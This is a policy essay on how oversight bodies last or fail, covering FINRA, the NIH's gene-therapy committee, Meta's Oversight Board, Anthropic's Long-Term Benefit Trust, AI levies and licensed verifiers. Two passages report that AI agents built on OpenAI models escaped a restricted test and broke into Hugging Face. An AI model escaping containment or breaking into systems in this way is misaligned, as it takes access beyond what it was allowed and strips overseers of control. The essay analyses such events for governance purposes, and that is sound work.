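These powers didn't prevent capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. The association owned Nasdaq and was responsible for policing the dealers, but in 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police them. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and separated its regulatory work from the running of the market.

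By then it had lasted more than half a century, and it would have lasted whether or not anyone noticed the problem, because the law required firms to have a regulator of this kind. It improved because of outside researchers and a supervising agency.

FINRA's close link to the government has created a different risk. A private body that can close a business starts to look like an arm of the state, so courts may insist that the state supervise it more closely. In November 2024, a federal appeals court found that Alpine Securities, a firm FINRA was trying to expel, would probably win its argument that the SEC had to review the expulsion before it took effect.

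### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. That year the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, whose work led to safety guidelines in 1976.

A university that took NIH money for this kind of research had to apply the guidelines to all of it, including privately funded projects, or risk losing its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding. Companies that received no grants could ignore the guidelines, although many followed them anyway.

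In 1997 the committee lost its role in approving gene therapy trials, leaving the decision to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and became an adviser. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then learned of 691 serious adverse events in trials that used the same type of virus. The guidelines required researchers to report such events at the time, but they had reported only 39. Nobody was checking whether researchers followed the rule, and even the threat to their grants hadn't made them comply. After Gelsinger's death the committee gained more authority to oversee trials, according to Young.

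In 2018 the heads of the NIH and the FDA proposed to end the committee's reviews of gene therapy. The final decision aimed to cut reporting that existing rules already covered (NIH, 2019). In 2019 a new committee with a broader remit, NExTRAC, took over and advised on new biotechnologies instead of individual trials.

James Wilson, a gene therapy researcher, wrote that the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was retiring "after a job well done" (Medical Xpress, 2018). He had led the institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, so he knew the field's dangers but also had a personal interest in how people remembered its oversight. But Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, saw the loss of the highest level of national review for risky genetic engineering. The 2018 article *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* objected that the committee's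 founders had believed scientists must earn public trust through openness.

Wilson's side has the better argument on safety reviews, because the FDA already had to approve each trial. But the critics are more persuasive on openness, since the FDA reviews trial applications in confidence, while the committee discussed them in public. The NIH also closed its national database of gene therapy studies.

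The guidelines are still in force, and universities still have to follow them to keep their grants. Control of research money therefore protected the rules but not the committee, which the NIH could close whenever it decided that its own staff and the FDA could manage without it. The committee's successor, NExTRAC, had no better protection. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, NExTRAC's members presented a plan for involving communities in research to the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, at a meeting he had already told them would be their last. He praised the plan for addressing a top priority.

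### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has funded it through an irrevocable trust, promising $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

The Oversight Board's greatest power is ruling on individual posts. In one case, it ruled that a deepfake video of a British politician was hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. But Meta worded its promise to obey cautiously. In the trust agreement, as amended in Oversight Board (2023), Meta says that it and its platforms "intend to follow" such decisions.

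Rulings on single posts are easy to obey, because Meta can remove one video without changing how it treats other posts. Policy recommendations can require much larger changes, and Meta is free to reject them, though it has to reply within 60 days. The board made more than 300 between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75 per cent, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for an advisory body, but the percentage gives a small change to a help page the same weight as a new policy on political speech.

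The board has had some influence on large questions. In 2021 it upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but told the company the suspension couldn't be indefinite, and the company then set it at two years. But Meta didn't need the board's consent when it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, and the board could only criticise the changes afterwards.

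The Oversight Board continues to criticise Meta. In October 2026 its co-chairs objected to the removal of an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protests in the United States, and to restrictions on accounts associated with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the board thought Meta's own safeguards should have caught the mistaken removal of the Instagram account.

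The money is now less secure. In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board through 2028. He didn't give the amount, which MediaPost puts at $13 million. If the 2024 pledge covers 2025 to 2027, the new money for 2028 is less than half that pledge's yearly amount. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta made a large cut this year, plans further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. Its sources also said Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

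An irrevocable trust gives a body time, since Meta can't withdraw the money to punish the board for a ruling, though it can decide not to add more. Cost-cutting seems a likelier reason for that than revenge, because Meta is spending heavily on AI and the board has criticised it for years without losing its funding. The board might also use the trust to create a new organisation that does similar work for other platforms. That would reduce its reliance on one company, but the new clients would have to agree to follow its rulings.

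### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a special share that lets its trustees choose members of the company's board. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, and says their power over the board would grow until they could select a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

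Anthropic had to publish more about who controls it when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, states that the trust can generally elect and remove most of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a separate share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either group.

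The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust could therefore become more powerful as founders leave.

But somebody may be able to change the rules before then. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such mechanism in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. If he is right, the trust's power depends on two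 groups that would probably take the same side in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when nearly all the staff backed the chief executive.

The trustees also have to act through other people. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the release of a model, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the company's managers. But the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so the trustees should have some warning.

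Early in October 2026, according to loops, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats. One of those four had been vacant since May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, one short of a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

Nobody can yet say whether the trust is effective. It was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but no public dispute followed. The trustees may have agreed with the change, improved it in private or had too little influence to stop it. Their independence will be easier to judge if they ever remove a director or block something the founders want.

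### Which of these conditions exist in AI?

AI developers share some of the utilities' fear of one another's accidents, but they also compete for the same customers. Suppose an accident at the worst-run nuclear plant would cost another utility $1 billion, and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The utility's expected loss is $10 million a year, so it would pay up to that much to remove the danger. An AI company might also lose $1 billion through new restrictions after a rival's accident, but gain $800 million from customers who left the rival. At the same 1 per cent risk, its expected loss is $2 million a year.

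Governments can influence how much one company's problems affect its competitors. The restrictions that followed Three Mile Island affected the whole nuclear industry, but when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, other developers could keep selling theirs. Six AI companies signed the White House accord soon after several had disclosed serious incidents, which suggests that companies feel some shared danger. But no law makes them help pay for a rival's accident.

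Insurance also has much less influence on AI companies than on reactor owners, who must have it to operate. An AI company can usually release a model without any. Insurers that cover AI have few past claims to guide their prices, and some have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves the risk with the developer or its customers, and no insurer inspects the model.

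Some places have regulators that could back up a voluntary body, since the EU and California can both fine developers of the most advanced models. The American government has shown that it can take a model offline, but that isn't enough to support a voluntary body. At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted on the same kind of bad management that INPO had criticised, so other utilities could see that INPO's warnings were worth heeding. By contrast, test results reportedly had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models.

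It is harder to find something that AI developers need and an oversight body could control. Federal contracts are the closest match for NIH grants, but a company with other customers can give up contracts more easily than most university laboratories can give up grants. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Computing power is a better candidate, because no developer can train an advanced model without it. Amazon and Google supply much of it, but both own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if they cut off the company's supply.

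The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI intends to certify auditors. Certification would give it power over developers only if customers, insurers or legislators rejected audits by uncertified auditors.

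## How can an oversight institution be designed to last?

Google, Twitter and Britain's technology department each closed an oversight body without needing anyone else's agreement. The people who set up such a body can limit that power in advance. Each of the seven design choices below addresses a failure that has already happened.

| Design choice | How it works | A failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
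| Statutory footing | Legislation sets out the body's existence, duties and powers | Britain's data ethics board ended when its members' terms ran out |
| Multi-year or levy funding | A law or contract fixes the body's income for several years | The Partnership on AI relies on yearly gifts |
| Shared appointments and removal only for cause | Several parties choose members, and nobody can dismiss one over a decision | Google picked its whole council, and one choice sank it |
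| Right to information | The body can demand documents and access to systems | New York City wouldn't give its task force a list of algorithms |
| Duty to publish | Findings come out by a set date | Officials told the American testing centre to pause its reports |
| Duty on the host to answer | The host replies in public, with reasons, by a deadline | Axon could reject its board's advice without explaining why |
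| Sunset clause naming a successor | The body ends on a fixed date unless renewed, and another institution takes over its work | Nothing replaced the published reports of DeepMind Health's reviewers |

### A place in law

A body established by statute continues if nobody acts, whereas Britain's advisory boards lapsed. Passing a statute takes time, and the body may lose its supporters in the meantime, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did. The main objection is that legislators may write the wrong powers into law and be slow to correct them. New York City's task force was established by law but had no right to see the systems it was studying.

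The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, has a stronger legal position than any voluntary body. The European Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), months before the act came into force. The office is part of the Commission's technology department and follows that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*.

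Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, the AI Office is a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, so any mention of the office legally means the Commission. *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to entrust enforcement to the office but leaves the Commission's "powers of organisation" intact. The Commission could therefore probably move the office's teams or merge them with others, but it would still have to enforce the rules, because only new legislation can remove that duty.

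Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, including the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require a developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can cost a developer up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

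The office can also make some promises credible. If a developer facing action over a serious risk offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them legally binding, which no one can do with the promises in the White House accord.

Legal powers don't guarantee enough staff to use them. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

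The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was prompt, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Who chooses the members, and who can dismiss them?

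A company can give up some of its control over an ethics board by contract. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee, instead of the company's directors, should appoint the first members, and that the board should choose later members itself. Removing a member would take a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, but not disagreement with the member's decisions.

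They also explain how an ethics board's decisions could bind the company. The board would be a separate legal entity, and a contract would require the company to comply with its decisions. The contract could let the company's directors overrule the board by the same voting majority. If the board had voted 8–4 against a product, as Axon's did, at least two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to go ahead with it.

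A company can ignore even a binding decision and launch a model anyway. The worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract, which a company expecting to earn billions from the model might accept. Separate boards also take longer to get information and to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to create such a powerful board, and the reluctant companies probably include those that need it most.

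A board that chooses its own members can become closed to outsiders. Dividing the appointments among several groups avoids this. For example, AI companies, the legislature and the national science academies might each choose three of nine members. No group would have a majority, but any two could outvote the third, whereas the Partnership on AI's board is split evenly between two groups, so neither can outvote the other. However, three appointers take longer to fill a vacancy than one, and each may choose people who simply defend its interests.

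American law now limits how far Congress can protect the members of a government body. In Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for cause, which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that had upheld this limit. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning, which has three main steps:

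1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
2. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them.
3. The president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run the agency.

But in Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection against removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow and says the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency couldn't claim a similar history.

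The president could thus probably dismiss the leaders of an American agency with the EU AI Office's powers at any time. A body that only tested models and published the results might be safer. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". His examples, though, were the courts and the Federal Reserve. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

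Congress could try putting an AI testing institute in the legislative branch, alongside its own auditor, the GAO. The institute could warn the public about a dangerous model but couldn't fine the developer or order the model offline. After Slaughter, Congress may have to choose between giving an AI body power over companies and protecting its leaders from dismissal by the president. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss officials appointed by the head of a department, which may matter for a testing centre inside the Commerce Department.

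Congress can still require the Senate's consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. These rules make an agency harder to misuse, but they also make it easier to paralyse, since a president could stop it from making decisions by dismissing enough members to break the quorum.

The ruling concerns federal officials, so a company can still protect its ethics board by contract. Other countries have their own rules on dismissal.

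### Information, publication and replies

A body with a right to information doesn't need a company's goodwill to get it. Developers have to spend time answering its requests, and the body needs good security because it will hold secrets that thieves and foreign governments want. Companies object that they will be less candid with a body that can use their answers against them.

The right to request documents is also of limited use to people who don't know what to ask for. In July 2026, AI agents using two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. A duty to report serious incidents would deal with this problem better.

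Whistleblowers can help too. The AI Office has opened a channel for them, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for employees who fear their managers, though they warn that this role is delicate and could make matters worse. An employee who reported a problem to a board with no power over the company would take a large risk for little benefit.

A duty to publish would have made it much harder for the White House to stop the American centre's reports on its model reviews. Such a duty works best with a deadline, because an official who has to publish "when appropriate" can wait indefinitely. A report may help attackers, though, and the nuclear industry's inspectors argue that secrecy keeps plant staff candid. A sensible compromise would be to list each completed test at once, so that outsiders at least know a report exists. The findings would follow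 after the developer has had 90 days to fix the problem, with a mark wherever officials have removed a passage.

Answering an oversight body's recommendations takes little effort, so a host has little excuse to refuse. Meta already has to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days. But a host can send an empty reply unless the rules require it to accept or reject each recommendation, give reasons and say when it will act. A reply also comes too late if the host has already acted. Axon's principles required it to consult its board before announcing the drone plan, but it faced no penalty when it didn't. A contract could set a penalty in advance for failing to consult.

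### A levy on six developers

Suppose a country wants an institute with $80 million a year, about as much as Britain spends on its own. It could pay for the institute through one annual appropriation from the legislature or share the cost among six large AI developers:

$80 million ÷ 6 ≈ $13.3 million each

That is a small sum for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than that every two hours. Legislators could also fix the levy for five years at a time, which is how long Brookings thought a new international body needed guaranteed funding.

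| Source of money | Budget after one payer withdraws | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary fees from six developers | $66.7 million | The institute makes cuts or finds a new member |
| Levy required by law | $80 million | The other five pay $16 million each |
| One annual appropriation | Nothing | The institute lives on its reserves, then closes |

A developer stops paying the levy only if it closes, merges with another company or leaves the market, and the law can then spread its share among the remaining developers. But the legislature can end an appropriation by leaving it out of the next budget.

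Voluntary fees carry a different risk. Suppose each payer, whether a developer or the legislature, has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. The expected loss is $8 million in both cases:

Six voluntary fees: 6 × 10% × $13.3 million ≈ $8 million

One appropriation: 10% × $80 million = $8 million

If each payer has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing, an institute with one payer has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its income. With six independent payers, the chance that at least one withdraws is 47 per cent, but the chance that all six do is only one in a million. An institute can plan for occasionally losing a sixth of its income much more easily than for losing all of it. But AI companies may not be independent, since a crash in technology shares could make several of them withdraw in the same year. A levy protects against this too, provided enough companies stay in business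 to pay it.

Equal shares are simple but unfair to smaller developers. If the largest of the six had revenue of $60 billion and the smallest $4 billion, an equal levy would take 15 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue as of the larger's. Legislators could charge a percentage of revenue instead. If the six had combined revenue of $140 billion, the rate would be 0.057 per cent, and the smallest would pay about $2.3 million. But the institute would then depend heavily on the largest company. If that company left, the rate for the others would have to rise to 0.1 per cent to keep the budget at $80 million.

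The main objection to a levy is that the companies paying it could gain influence over the institute. The risk is smaller than with a gift, because a company can't withhold a levy after a bad report. But it can lobby legislators to lower the rate, and legislators can also limit how much the institute may spend.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed making much of this oversight compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible companies can pull others along through competition for staff and customers. He says that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once those candidates tell them. But he now wants legislation as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for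 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five elements:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.
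3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advanced across the industry.

Evaluators working inside companies could learn what to ask for, because they would see the work as it happened. But they might come to share the views of the people they work beside. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, though developers would worry about evaluators carrying secrets to a rival.

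The fourth element shows what a company will do alone and what it thinks everyone should have to do. Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). As with the pause that Anthropic abandoned, a longer wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too. Stanton reports that Amodei also warned that self-regulation by large technology companies isn't enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger everyone.

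David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In his view, large developers want rules that keep competitors out. Capture can also mean that an agency goes easy on the industry it regulates, and one law could cause both problems.

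Sacks is right about fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $5 million audit would take 10 per cent of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 million, but only 0.01 per cent if it brings in $50 billion. Anthropic could also gain from a law that made its rivals adopt practices it already follows. But Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so most small companies' models would fall outside it if legislators defined "frontier" well. California's safety law, for example, uses a revenue threshold.

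A law that covered only the largest companies would miss some of the danger. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise, because they may end up with few safeguards. But a law that covered every small model would be open to Sacks's objection. Legislators could instead set the threshold by what a model can do and use the levy to pay for testing small developers' models.

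According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. One advantage of liability is that courts already exist and no AI company or minister can close them. But a court usually acts after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to connect the harm to a particular product. A developer may also be unable to pay for a very large disaster. Liability could make companies more careful, but it can't replace tests before release.

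### Licensed verifiers

The outside organisations in Amodei's second element are a form of independent verification organisation, a private body that checks AI developers under a government licence. The 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets* proposes a fuller version, in which the government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy oversight from one of those regulators.

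Under this design, if a verifier lost its staff or closed, developers could move to another and would still have to get their models tested. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund had no independent administrator ready to take over when the Meridian Institute closed.

Licensing still needs a capable public agency to judge whether the verifiers do good work. The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. A verifier that fails a famous model may lose its best client, and other verifiers will notice. The government can weaken this incentive by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common levy. It could also have a second verifier repeat a sample of the tests, and withdraw the licence of any verifier that often missed serious problems.

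The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify auditors itself. If the government licensed them instead, the companies behind the authority couldn't weaken the standard for their own auditors by withdrawing support.

Congress may consider such ideas in 2027. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto their bills, and overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits, so companies may get a chance to show whether they will support a specific bill.

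### Hard to abolish or able to change?

A law that protects an oversight body from the organization that hosts it also makes the body harder to update. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow. A legislature can easily spend four years on one law, the same time it took AI systems to go from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at large AI companies.

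The break-in at Hugging Face exposed this weakness in the AI Act. OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test, and the act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the EU could take action. Legislators had assumed that the main danger would begin when a company put its model on the market. More staff would not give the AI Office the power to change that exemption.

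A voluntary body could change its rules in a week, but its host could weaken them just as quickly. The American centre, for example, quickly turned to testing AI agents, but a commerce secretary could also give it the task of resisting foreign regulation just by making an announcement.

*International AI Institutions* leaves open how a new organisation should update its mandate as AI changes. One answer is to divide the rules by how often they need to change. A statute would fix the body's purpose, income, right to information and duty to publish. The body would decide which tests to run and how dangerous a result must be before it acts. The EU has partly done this by pairing a binding act with a code of practice that is easier to revise.

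Mission drift can still begin in the flexible part of a body's mandate. A body told to "test for serious risks" could drop a risk that its host found embarrassing and still obey the law. The statute can make this harder by requiring public notice of any change, written reasons and the support of members chosen by more than one party. But Schuett and colleagues warn that a board with too high a voting threshold may be unable to decide anything. A body should therefore be able to add a new test by simple majority but need a larger majority to stop studying a risk named in its founding law.

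A sunset clause makes legislators review the parts of an institution that only they can change. However, each renewal brings a political fight, and good staff may leave as the expiry date approaches. The main objection is that opponents can end the body by doing nothing, much as ministers ended Britain's advisory boards.

Naming a successor changes that default. If legislators let an AI testing institute expire, for example, its duties, records and remaining money would pass to the national standards agency instead of disappearing. Legislators should check at each renewal that the successor is still suitable. The expiry date should also suit the institution's work. A committee that writes guidelines might need two years, while a testing institute would need long enough to hire specialists and follow several generations of models. The institute's renewal vote should come at least a year before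 it expires, so that staff know whether to stay.
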